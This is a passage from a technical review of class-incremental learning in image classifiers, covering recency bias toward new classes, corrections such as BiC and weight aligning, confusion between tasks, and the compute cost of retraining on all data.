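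Training should lower fox scores on otter photographs, but it does harm by also changing the scores on fox photographs. Under the table's assumptions, each logit on a fox photograph $x'$ shifts by its change on the otter photograph $x$ times $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$, the product from the earlier formula for a frozen feature extractor. This product would be zero if the two feature vectors were at right angles. But most image classifiers end their feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, consider it reasonable to assume that no feature is negative. The product is then positive if the two photographs share even one active feature, such as one that responds to fur. With a product of 0.6, the step in the table lowers the fox's logit on the fox photograph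 by 0.40 and raises the otter's by 0.55. Most networks also add a constant to each class's score. This constant doesn't depend on the features, so for an old class it falls with every new photograph.

### Leaving the old output weights alone

Restricting the softmax to the current task's classes removes this push, because the old logits then receive no gradient, but in the running example it raised final accuracy only from 7.9% to 10.1%. The other causes can therefore produce almost the whole collapse by themselves.

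Computing the loss over only the new classes leaves at least two problems. Features still drift, and nothing ties the new scores to the old ones. Adding 5 to the logit of every new class would leave this loss unchanged. If foxes and otters are learned in separate tasks, the network is also never trained to give a fox photograph a low otter score. Masana and colleagues therefore say that the outputs of separately learned tasks may not be comparable.

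The survey's task-incremental figures help separate these errors. With the task known, the same variant reaches 38.3%. Any image classified correctly among all hundred classes is also classified correctly within its own task, so if both figures describe the same trained networks, about 28% of the test images are correct within their task but are assigned to a class from another task when all classes are considered. About 62% are misclassified even among their own task's ten classes, and no adjustment between tasks can correct them. Learning without forgetting (LwF) reaches 76.6% with the task known and 30.2% without it, so about 46% of the images are lost to a class from another task and only 23% are wrong within their own. Better protection against drift therefore makes confusion between tasks the larger source of error.

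Freezing output weights works better when old classes return in later tasks. In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025), which studies this setting, freezing the output weights of absent classes removes much of the recency bias from Memory Aware Synapses, a weight-penalty method. This is probably because training updates a class's weight vector to fit the current features each time the class returns.

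Variants of the restricted softmax are still in use. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists one that includes only the classes in the current batch of images and another that uses separate softmax functions for old and new classes.

### Why stored images leave a bias

Replay puts some images of the old classes back into training, but far fewer than there are of the new classes. With 2,000 exemplars and 90 old classes, the model trains on about 22 images of each old class and 500 of each new one.

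The gradient shows what this imbalance does. When training has settled, the gradient of each class's constant is zero on average, which means that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} p_k(x) = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $n_k$ the number from class $k$. The network's average probability for a class thus matches the class's share of the training set. This is about 7% for each new class and 0.3% for each old one. Together the ten new classes receive 71% of the probability, though they supply only 10% of the test images. For an image whose features carry no information, a new class's logit would be higher than an old one's by $\log(500/22) \approx 3.1$. A clear photograph of a fox can overcome that handicap, but a blurred one may not.

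The imbalance also grows with each task. With the same 2,000 exemplars, each old class has 200 images during the second task, so the ratio is 2.5 to 1. By the tenth task, it is more than 22 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues counted the resulting errors for a network trained with replay on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes. Of the 8,000 test images from old classes, the network misclassified 5,360, and it assigned 4,027 of these, or 75%, to the newest 20 classes. An even spread of errors over the wrong classes would have put about 20% there. The network misclassified only 314 of the 2,000 test images from the newest classes.

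Adding distillation reduced confusion among the old classes from 1,333 errors to 1,012, but increased the errors in favour of new classes to 4,314. The distillation loss compares only the old classes' outputs with each other. A fox photograph can therefore receive a very high otter score without increasing that loss, as long as the proportions between fox and badger stay the same.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, tested how much of the damage lies in the output layer by freezing a network's feature extractor and retraining only the output layer on all the images, including those that replay had discarded. Final accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.9% on the same five-task split with 2,000 exemplars. The features could therefore support accuracy about 20 points higher than the biased output layer achieved. Training the whole network on all the data gave still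 higher accuracy, so the features had also degraded.

Unequal numbers are only one reason a small store of images is not enough for the output layer. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) compared the network's own accuracy with that of a linear probe for many amounts of replay. A small store was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but the gap in accuracy between the probe and the output layer closed only when the store approached the full dataset. After long training, the few stored fox images have nearly identical features, so many boundaries separate them perfectly from the otters. Unseen fox images vary more, and some fall on the wrong side of the boundary the network learns.

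If classes are rare enough in training, their output weights can collapse to the same constant vector. Lanzillotta and colleagues find that batches that represent all classes equally counteract this collapse. These batches still lack the variety of the discarded photographs.

### Corrections from 2016 to 2019

The early corrections either bypass the output layer, retrain it or rescale it. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, bypassed it. Their network uses an output layer during training, but classifies a test image by comparing its features with the average features of each class's exemplars:

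$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{x' \in P_k}\phi(x'), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_k \,\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of exemplars for class $k$, and all feature vectors and averages have length 1. When the feature extractor changes, the method recomputes the averages from the stored images, so they can't become outdated as a frozen weight vector can. The number of training images per class has no direct effect on the comparison. However, about 20 exemplars may give a poor estimate of the true average.

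*End-to-End Incremental Learning* (Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) describes EEIL, a method that follows normal training on each task with a second stage using the same number of images from every class. Normal training lasts 40 passes over the data, and the balanced stage lasts 30 more, with a starting step size one tenth as large. Balancing the classes means discarding most of the new images for the second stage, so a temporary distillation loss protects what the network has just learned about the new classes. Masana and colleagues note that the network may overfit the few exemplars in this stage.

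Bias correction (BiC), the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, leaves the trained network as it is and adjusts only the logits of the new classes:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ \alpha\, o_k + \beta & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class}\end{cases}$$

It learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss on a small set of images, with equal numbers per class, held out from the main training. Exemplars used in that training are unsuitable because the network has seen them so often that its scores for them no longer resemble those for unseen photographs. With 25 exemplars per old class, holding out a tenth provides two or three images per class, or about 200 old images in total, for fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Holding out more makes the learned features worse. Final accuracy fell from 56.7% with a tenth of the exemplars held out to 51.2%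 with four tenths.

BiC needs old images for this last step. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) adapts BiC to work without them, with separate corrections for the classes learned at each earlier stage.

The length of the weight vectors offers a way to correct the bias without held-out images. Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors of all classes had roughly equal lengths after the first task, but that the newest classes' vectors were much longer after every later one. Their method, weight aligning, multiplies all new vectors by

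$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of the old weight vectors}}{\text{mean length of the new weight vectors}}$$

If the new vectors are on average 1.5 times as long, $\gamma$ is 0.67. An otter logit of 4.5 on a fox photograph becomes 3.0 and no longer exceeds a fox logit of 4. The ranking among the new classes does not change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that length is an imperfect guide to how high a class scores. Large negative weights make a vector longer, but they lower the score when the features are non-negative.

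LUCIR, which Hou and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the influence of length during training as well. It computes each logit from the angle between the features and the weight vector:

$$o_k = s\,\frac{\phi(x)^\top w_k}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

The network learns the scale $s$, which is the same for all classes. A new class can no longer score highest because its vector is long, but its vector can still point in a direction that gives it the highest score on too many images of old classes.

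### How well the early corrections work

Masana and colleagues tested several of these methods on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, with a ResNet-32 and 2,000 exemplars. Their comparison also includes IL2M, which rescales old classes' probabilities using averages saved when the network first learned those classes. The last column summarizes the confusion matrices after the final task.

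| Method | Correction | Final accuracy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | None | 40.9% | Clear, towards new classes |
| iCaRL | Nearest mean of exemplars | 43.5% | Mostly gone |
| IL2M | Rescaling from saved averages | 45.6% | Mostly gone |
| BiC | Learned rescaling of new logits | 45.7% | Reversed, towards old classes |
| LUCIR | Normalised weights and features | 47.3% | Some, increasing gradually with recency |
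| EEIL | Balanced fine-tuning | 47.6% | Some, towards new classes |

All five corrections help, but the two most accurate methods still favour recent classes. Treating old and new classes equally is evidently not enough for high accuracy, since a classifier could spread its errors evenly over all tasks and still make many of them. BiC overcorrects and favours the old classes, which the survey attributes to the small number of held-out images.

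The table doesn't isolate the effect of each correction, because the methods differ in other ways too. Several use distillation, for instance. In the survey's ten-task experiment, adding LwF's distillation to replay lowered final accuracy from 37.9% to 30.8%. Distillation may therefore cancel part of a method's gain from correcting the bias.

The survey's figure for BiC is also much lower than others have found. Wu and colleagues report 56.7% with the same dataset, type of network, number of tasks and number of exemplars. Their uncorrected replay reached 39.8%, close to the survey's 40.9%, so the disagreement is about how much the correction helps. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar 57.9% for replay plus BiC. The survey chose its training settings task by task, without using data from other tasks, which may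 explain some of the difference. Since the result for a single method varies by eleven points, a ranking based on gaps of one or two points means little.

The benefit of bias correction also depends on the images. When Masana and colleagues trained a network on flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions in turn, keeping five exemplars per class, the bias-correcting methods had no clear advantage over plain replay. They suspect that errors from other causes dominate when tasks differ this much.

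### What recent work has found

Rescaling the output weights remains common, and researchers are still refining it. In *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025), renormalising the weights after every task makes the network predict classes from each task about equally often. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) addresses tasks of varying size. When a task adds only a few classes, the mean length of their weight vectors depends heavily on each one, and full weight aligning may shrink them too much. The paper proposes applying only part of the correction in such cases.

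Other recent studies examine differences among the old classes, which a single correction for all new classes can't remove. *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning* (Ma and Zhu, 2026) finds that classes from early tasks fare worse than those from later ones, even with equal numbers of exemplars. Even after weight aligning, the network rarely predicts an early class but is usually right when it does.

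Ma and Zhu attribute it to timing. They give each class a running score $Q_k$, which rises with every image of that class, falls with every image of another, and gradually loses its memory of older images. Their loss then reduces the downward push on classes with a low score:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{o_y}}{e^{o_y} + c\sum_{k\neq y}\left(Q_k/Q_{\max}\right)^r e^{o_k}}$$

The constant $c$ makes this equal to the ordinary loss when images of all classes arrive evenly, and $r$ sets the strength of the protection. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 20 exemplars per class, the change raised the final accuracy of five existing methods by 1.2 to 3.5 points. For iCaRL on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 32.8%. Too much protection lowers accuracy, as it does with BiC. With plain replay on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 42.4% with the ordinary loss, 47.6% with the best setting, and at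 most 38.9% with the largest value of $r$.

These gains show that the adjustment is useful, but they don't prove that timing causes the pattern. An early class has also been through more sessions of feature drift, which would reduce its accuracy even if the output layer treated all old classes alike.

Forgetting can be just as uneven within a task. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, gave every old class the same share of exemplars and followed each class through many training sessions. In 12% of the sessions, the network heavily forgot the worst-affected class, while its accuracy on the least-affected class rose slightly above the level it had reached when it first learned that class.

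The gradient formula suggests a reason. An old class that resembles the new ones, like the fox in the first example, starts with a higher probability on their images and so receives a stronger push. However, resemblance measured before the session predicts the outcome only moderately well in the second task and poorly after that. Tamajo and colleagues had more success with three quantities they measured throughout training. One is the push from new images on a class's output weights. The best single predictor was the difference between the gradients from a class's exemplars and those its full set of original images would have produced. This difference tended to be larger for classes under a stronger push, and controlled experiments suggest that the push contributes to it. If so, the shortage of old images and the push from new ones reinforce each other.

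Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, measured how much of the difference between replay methods comes from recency bias alone. After training, they added the same number to the logits of all the newest task's classes, chosen so that the network's average probability for that task matched its true share of the images. This is BiC's correction with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. It can't change which class scores highest within the newest task or among the older classes, so any accuracy it recovers comes from correcting cases where the network confused new classes with older ones.

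On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, ER-ACE, which changes how new and stored images contribute to the loss, beat plain replay by 12.8 points before the correction and by 0.3 points after it. Almost all of its advantage therefore came from having less bias. Two methods that store the network's logits with each exemplar and train the network to reproduce them still beat plain replay by about 5 points after the correction.

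The stored logits include scores for classes that the network hadn't yet learned when the image was saved, and reproducing them keeps those classes' scores low on old photographs. In further experiments, removing this constraint lowered accuracy by 14.9 points before the correction but only 1.8 after it. The exact values hardly mattered, since a constant of −2 worked about as well. When Deng and colleagues took the scores for classes the network had already learned and reassigned them among the wrong classes within each task, accuracy fell by 4.3 points before the correction and 4.0 after it. An image's second and third most likely classes carry information about how the old classes relate to one another, and shifting the balance between old and new classes can't restore it.

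## Why classes learned at different times are confused

A network that learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses, may do both well and still mistake a cat for a cow. In this example from van de Ven and colleagues, fine-tuning never uses a batch that contains both cats and cows. Training on photographs of cows lowers the score for the cat class, but with no cats in the batch, the network can reduce the loss by lowering that score on every image, without learning how the two animals differ. Researchers call the resulting errors inter-task confusion.

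Protecting old weights can't prevent these errors, because the network never learned to tell classes from different tasks apart and may lack the features to do so. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with coloured shapes. If colour is enough to separate the classes within each task, the network can learn each task without using shape, but it will need shape to separate two classes of the same colour from different tasks.

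### The comparisons missing from training

Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, treat a classifier as a collection of two-way classifiers, one for each pair of classes. If $\rho_{kl}$ is the loss on the choice between classes $k$ and $l$, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs within a task}} \rho_{kl} \; + \sum_{\text{pairs across tasks}} \rho_{kl}$$

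Training task by task minimises only the first sum. Four of the six pairs of animals are split across tasks. When CIFAR-100 is divided into ten tasks, only 450 of its 4,950 pairs of classes are within a task. These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since many of the missing comparisons are between classes that are easy to tell apart, such as leopard and chair.

Khademi Nori and Kim prove that a network which minimises the first sum perfectly, and so forgets nothing, is still not optimal overall. The proof assumes that the best weights for the first sum are not also the best for the total, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A large network may have many weight settings that are equally good within tasks, and some of them may also separate the tasks well. Training on one task at a time does not favour those settings.

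Khademi Nori and Kim also hypothesize that methods which only prevent forgetting can't exceed $100/T$ percent accuracy after $T$ equal tasks. In their own CIFAR-100 runs, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reached 8.4% and distillation reached 9.8% after ten tasks, both under the 10% limit. But learning without forgetting (LwF) reached 30.2% in the survey by Masana and colleagues, three times the proposed limit. Khademi Nori and Kim acknowledge the discrepancy but don't explain it. Evidently, features learned within tasks carry some information about how the tasks differ.

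Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, prove that a learner can master every task separately and still fail when the tasks are combined. They also prove that success is possible in principle if the learner forgets nothing and can learn to recognise images that belong to none of a task's classes. The second condition comes from a theory the same group published a year earlier.

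### Finding the task and then the class

That theory, which Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, set out, splits each prediction in two. If class $c$ belongs to task $t$, then

$$P(c \mid x) = P(c \mid t, x)\; P(t \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability of the class among its own task's classes, and the second is the probability of the task. Suppose a network is given an image of a cat. It assigns probabilities of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog within the first task, and 0.7 to cow and 0.3 to horse within the second. If it assigns 0.4 to the first task and 0.6 to the second, cat gets $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ and cow gets $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, so the network predicts cow. Even if the network were certain that the animal was a cat rather than a dog, cat's probability would rise only to 0.40, still below cow's 0.42.

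Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss splits exactly:

$$-\log P(c \mid x) = -\log P(c \mid t, x) \; - \; \log P(t \mid x)$$

For the cat, the loss of 1.02 is the sum of 0.11 for the class and 0.92 for the task, up to rounding. Neither part can be negative, so the total is small only when both are small. Kim and colleagues mean this when they call good prediction within tasks and good identification of the task necessary and sufficient.

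They then connect task identification to an established problem, the detection of unfamiliar inputs (also called out-of-distribution detection). A detector for the cat-and-dog task estimates the probability $d_1(x)$ that an image shows either of those animals rather than something else. With one detector per task, dividing by the sum gives task probabilities:

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{d_t(x)}{\sum_k d_k(x)}$$

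Kim and colleagues prove that good detectors guarantee good task identification, and that good task identification provides good detectors. However, the detectors' errors add up across tasks. If the correct task's detector outputs 0.9 and every other detector outputs 0.1, the correct task gets a probability of 0.9 with two tasks but 0.5 with ten. Raising the ten-task probability to 0.92 takes outputs of 0.99 and 0.01.

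A general detector may also be unsuitable. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary detectors ignore useful information that a class-incremental learner has from learning the other tasks, including any images it has stored from them. Their method uses likelihood ratios to predict the task.

### What the theorem does and does not show

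The decomposition is a rule of probability, so it holds for every classifier, including one trained on all the data together. It therefore can't explain why a network identifies tasks poorly. Missing comparisons, recency bias and feature drift can all lower the second factor. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory describes what a good classifier must achieve but not how to achieve it.

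One method they tested, HAT, reserves parts of the network for each task and protects them during later training, so it forgets almost nothing. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, its accuracy is 84.0% when the task is known but only 41.1% when it isn't. With twenty tasks of five classes each, accuracy is about the same when the task is known, at 85.0%, but falls to 25.6% when it isn't. Near-perfect retention of each task is therefore far from enough for accurate classification when the task is unknown.

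Kim and colleagues then trained each task's part of HAT with CSI, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that uses rotated copies of the training images as artificial negative examples. Accuracy on the ten tasks rose from 41.1% to 63.3% without any stored images. Not all of this gain came from better task identification, because accuracy with the task known also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%, but that smaller improvement can't explain most of it. The result also means that a network can learn to separate classes from different tasks without training on them together. Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary training captures only some of the images' features, and may miss those that distinguish a task's classes from unfamiliar ones.

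Better detection doesn't always mean better accuracy, though. The usual score for a detector is the probability that it ranks a random image from its own task above one from another task. When Kim and colleagues applied a different detection technique to LwF with replay, this score fell from 88.3% to 87.1%, yet accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. They attribute the gain to a side effect of the technique, which reduced LwF's strong bias towards later tasks. The score compares images within a single detector, so it isn't affected when one task's outputs are too high for all images.

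### How often the network finds the right task

The same decomposition gives a rough estimate for the methods in Masana and colleagues' survey. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, LwF's accuracy is 30.2%, compared with 76.6% when the task is known. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that LwF identifies the task about 39% of the time. The table lists estimates calculated the same way for earlier stages and for two other methods.

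| Estimated rate of finding the right task | After 2 tasks | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 64% | 37% | 26% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65% | 36% | 23% |
| Learning without forgetting | 77% | 54% | 39% |

The division assumes that the network is equally likely to find the right task whether or not it would classify the image correctly within that task. This is a simplification, since blur in a photograph probably makes both the task and the class harder to identify. Without the assumption, the rate for LwF could be from 30.2%, if the network never finds the right task for the images it gets wrong within their task, to 53.6%, if it always does.

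When the task is known, LwF's accuracy rises slightly over the sequence, so the decline in its overall accuracy comes entirely from choosing the wrong task. EWC's estimated rate of choosing the right task is no higher than fine-tuning's, so what its penalty preserves seems to help only in distinguishing classes within a task.

Some published measures of confusion are harder to interpret because most of the possible wrong answers belong to other tasks. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks, 90 of the 99 wrong answers for any image belong to other tasks, so errors spread evenly over them would be between tasks 90.9% of the time. *DRDN* (2026) reports nearly the same rate, 90.4%, for DyTox, a transformer that adds a learned vector for each task. It concludes that interference between tasks is the dominant cause of failure, but chance alone would give about that rate. The paper's own method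 has a rate of 78.3%, so its errors fall within the right task more often than chance would predict.

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) trains a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and measures the share of old-digit images that the network classifies as new digits. Its method for protecting the old outputs reduces this share from 100% to 0%. A network that classified every image as an old digit would also score 0%, so the measure can't distinguish better separation of the tasks from a shift in bias toward the old digits.

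### The same methods in three scenarios

Van de Ven and colleagues tested a wide range of methods in three scenarios, where the task is known (task-incremental), irrelevant (domain-incremental) or hidden (class-incremental). The table gives final accuracy in percent on Split MNIST and on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. In the domain-incremental scenario on CIFAR-100, the model predicts which of the ten positions within its task a class holds. The fine-tuning and joint-training rows are the lower and upper references.

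| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR, task | CIFAR, domain | CIFAR, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| *Separate parts per task* | | | | | | |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| XdG (random subset of units per task) | 99.1 | – | – | 69.9 | – | – |
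| *Weight penalties* | | | | | | |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| *Output constraints* | | | | | | |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| FROMP (on stored images) | 99.1 | 84.9 | 77.4 | – | – | – |
| *Replay* | | | | | | |
| Generated images (DGR) | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Generated features (BI-R) | 99.6 | 97.3 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
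| Stored images (ER) | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Stored images limit each step (A-GEM) | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| *Templates for each class* | | | | | | |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.5 | – | – | 37.8 |

The methods that store images keep 100 per class. On CIFAR-100, all methods use frozen convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, so the differences between the methods come from the layers above.

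On CIFAR-100, LwF nearly matches joint training when the model is told which task each image belongs to (78.6% against 78.8%), but reaches only about half of joint training's accuracy when the task is hidden. Joint training also loses 29 points when the task is hidden, because choosing among a hundred classes is harder than choosing among ten. LwF loses 24 points more than that. Since its accuracy within tasks is almost the same as joint training's, the extra loss must come from confusing classes from different tasks.

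EWC and synaptic intelligence, which both penalise changes to important weights, fall almost to the level of fine-tuning. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that such methods preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns to separate 2 from 3, but provide no way to compare 1 with 2. They think this comparison may have to happen either during training, through replay, or during classification, through a template for each class.

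Missing comparisons may not fully explain this failure. The loss in these experiments covers the outputs of all classes at every stage, and the resulting recency bias alone could lower EWC's accuracy to about 20% on Split MNIST. In the domain-incremental scenario, the network doesn't need to identify the task, but EWC still reaches only 63.0%, compared with 98.6% for joint training. A weight penalty doesn't have to fail this badly, since Liu and Chang's corrected version of EWC reached 29.4% on CIFAR-100 with the task unknown.

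The generative classifier provides the strongest evidence for comparing classes at test time. It trains a separate model of each class's features and picks the class whose model best fits a test image. It never trains on two classes together, yet comes within three points of joint training on CIFAR-100. Khademi Nori and Kim predict this advantage, because a model of cats alone doesn't need to be trained on cats alongside other classes. But the method uses up to three times as many parameters as the others, and it relies on pretrained layers for general features that a network trained from scratch would have to learn.

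Replaying stored images works fairly well in every scenario, but replaying generated images fails on CIFAR-100, probably because photographs are much harder to generate than digits.

### How much depends on features learned across tasks

If inter-task confusion arises because the network never learns features such as shape in the earlier example, then training without comparing classes across tasks should seriously reduce accuracy even when no data are missing. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested this with two versions of replay on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-32. One trains the feature extractor with a softmax over all classes. The other uses a separate softmax for each task, so the extractor is never trained to separate classes from different tasks. Both versions then freeze the feature extractor and retrain the output layer on the same number of images from each class.

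| Images kept per class, ten tasks | Features compared across tasks | Features compared only within tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% | −1.0 |
| 10 | 31.5% | 27.4% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% | 5.8 |
| All 500 | 66.8% | 56.6% | 10.2 |

When all images are available, learning features across tasks raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points with ten tasks and about 15 with twenty (67.0% against 51.8%). The larger gain with twenty tasks is expected, since each task covers fewer of the comparisons between classes. Replay with 20 exemplars per class already captures about half of this benefit. In the ten-task case, the remaining half accounts for only 4 or 5 of the 26 points between replay with 20 exemplars and training on the full data. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that most of the gap has other causes.

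This weakens the claim that missing features are the main problem, at least when the learner can keep some old images. An output layer trained to compare all the classes reaches 56.6% accuracy using features trained only within tasks, so those features must already contain much of the information needed to tell a cat from a cow. The experiment provides less evidence about inter-task confusion as a whole, because both versions let the output layer compare classes from different tasks. Without exemplars, the output layer would have no old images to compare with the new ones.

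The same study argues that forgetting is not the main cause either. Its cumulative measure is the fall in accuracy on the first $k$ tasks as later tasks are learned, with only the classes from those $k$ tasks as possible answers. With 20 exemplars per class and ten tasks, the average fall is 0.4 points, compared with 28.8 on the usual forgetting measure. The new measure avoids counting the effect of a growing number of classes as forgetting, but it can also miss real losses. With five exemplars per class and twenty tasks, the fall is only 1.1 points, even though the network ends at 12.5% accuracy. If learning task $k$ damages performance on the earlier tasks, accuracy on the first $k$ tasks is already low when it is first measured and has little room to fall.

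Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues think much of the remaining gap reflects a lack of knowledge transfer. More old images improve accuracy within tasks, and the network then also identifies the correct task more often. Better features in general may therefore help separate tasks more than features learned specifically to separate them.

### When the tasks look very different

Correcting recency bias gave no clear advantage on Masana and colleagues' sequence of six datasets with five exemplars per class, even though differences as large as those between flowers and aircraft might seem to make tasks easy to identify. On a sequence of 25 tasks of faces, also with five exemplars per class, three of the bias-correcting methods did best, led by LUCIR at 73.0%, about four points above plain replay.

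The survey suggests that inter-task confusion becomes the main cause of errors when the kind of image changes this much. But it also says that forgetting from large weight and feature drift seems to dominate. It doesn't report accuracy when the model is told which task each image belongs to, which would help separate the two causes. The result shows that rescaling scores isn't enough on such a sequence, but not that confusion between tasks is the reason.

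### Confusion in pretrained models

Pretraining makes it much easier to identify which task an image belongs to. *MoTE* (2025) reports that EASE, a method for pretrained models, identifies the right task for 88% of test images on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, about twice the estimate for LwF trained from scratch. On ImageNet-A, a harder dataset, EASE does so for 58%.

Most of the remaining errors still come from confusing one task with another. In *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained transformer to each task in turn and tested it on five datasets. Telling the finished network which task an image came from corrected around 80% of its errors on average. This figure is better evidence of task confusion than the share of errors that fall between tasks, because the same information would correct only about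 9% of the errors of a network that guessed at random among ten tasks of ten classes each.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether some tasks produced higher scores than others. They standardised each task's highest score, using its mean and spread on that task's own training images. Accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +0.4 points, so differences in scale were not the main problem. Part of the error came instead from feature directions that a task's own images rarely use. Training on those images barely constrains how the task's output weights respond in these directions, and images from other tasks tended to raise the task's scores there.

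Their remedy reduces the influence of these directions and checks how well an image fits each task's stored feature statistics. It requires no further training or old images. It raised final accuracy in all 40 combinations of eight existing methods and the five datasets, by 4.4 points on average.

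## What retraining on all the data costs in computation

Joint training deals with every cause of error described so far, but the network has to process every old photograph again whenever new classes arrive, so each update takes more computation than the one before.

### How the cost grows

Suppose the classes arrive in $T$ equal tasks, and call the cost of training on one task's images a task-load. Retraining from scratch after task $t$ costs $t$ task-loads, so the whole sequence costs

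$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For $T$ tasks of equal size, retraining on all the data seen so far each time a task arrives takes $(T+1)/2$ times as much computation as training on each task once. That is 5.5 times as much for ten tasks and 50.5 times as much for a hundred.

This calculation assumes that every session makes the same number of passes over its images and that the classifier has to work after every task. If it has to work only after the last task, a single joint training run is enough. That run takes $T$ task-loads, the same as fine-tuning through the whole sequence, so the extra computation comes entirely from repeating the training after each task.

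Retraining less often therefore saves a lot of computation. If the operator retrains only after every $m$ tasks, the ratio falls to $(T/m+1)/2$. With a hundred tasks and a retraining after every tenth, it is 5.5 instead of 50.5, but the classifier can't recognise some classes until nine more tasks have arrived.

Retraining on all the data is most wasteful when only a few classes are added. Adding one class to a classifier already trained on 1,000 means processing about a thousand times as many images as the new class contains.

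### A ResNet-50 on ImageNet

*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy needed to train a ResNet-50 on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. On one A100, a common data-centre GPU, each pass over the images used 0.394 kWh. A run of 300 passes, which the paper treats as representative, uses about 118 kWh, compared with about 8 kWh to store the images for a year.

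At the A100's rated power of 400 watts, 118 kWh corresponds to roughly 300 hours, or twelve days. The real time would be shorter if the measurement covers other parts of the computer as well as the GPU. *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) gives a cloud price of $4.05 an hour for an A100, so the run would cost about $1,200. Prices vary a great deal. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) estimates that 3,700 GPU-hours can cost up to $40,000 on public clouds, and at that rate the same run would cost about $3,200.

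A ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion multiply-add operations on a photograph of the usual size, and calculating the gradients takes roughly 8 billion more. Training therefore takes about 12 billion operations per image in each pass through the data. The table shows how much computation retraining takes if the 1,000 classes arrive in equal tasks.

| | One run on all classes | Retraining after each of 10 tasks | Retraining after each of 100 tasks |
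|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add operations | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Hours on one A100 | 300 | 1,600 | 15,000 |
| Energy | 118 kWh | 650 kWh | 6,000 kWh |
| Price at $4.05 an hour | $1,200 | $6,600 | $60,000 |

Many companies could afford any of these sums. But the last of the hundred updates costs $1,200 to add ten classes, 100 times the $12 it would cost to train on those classes' images alone.

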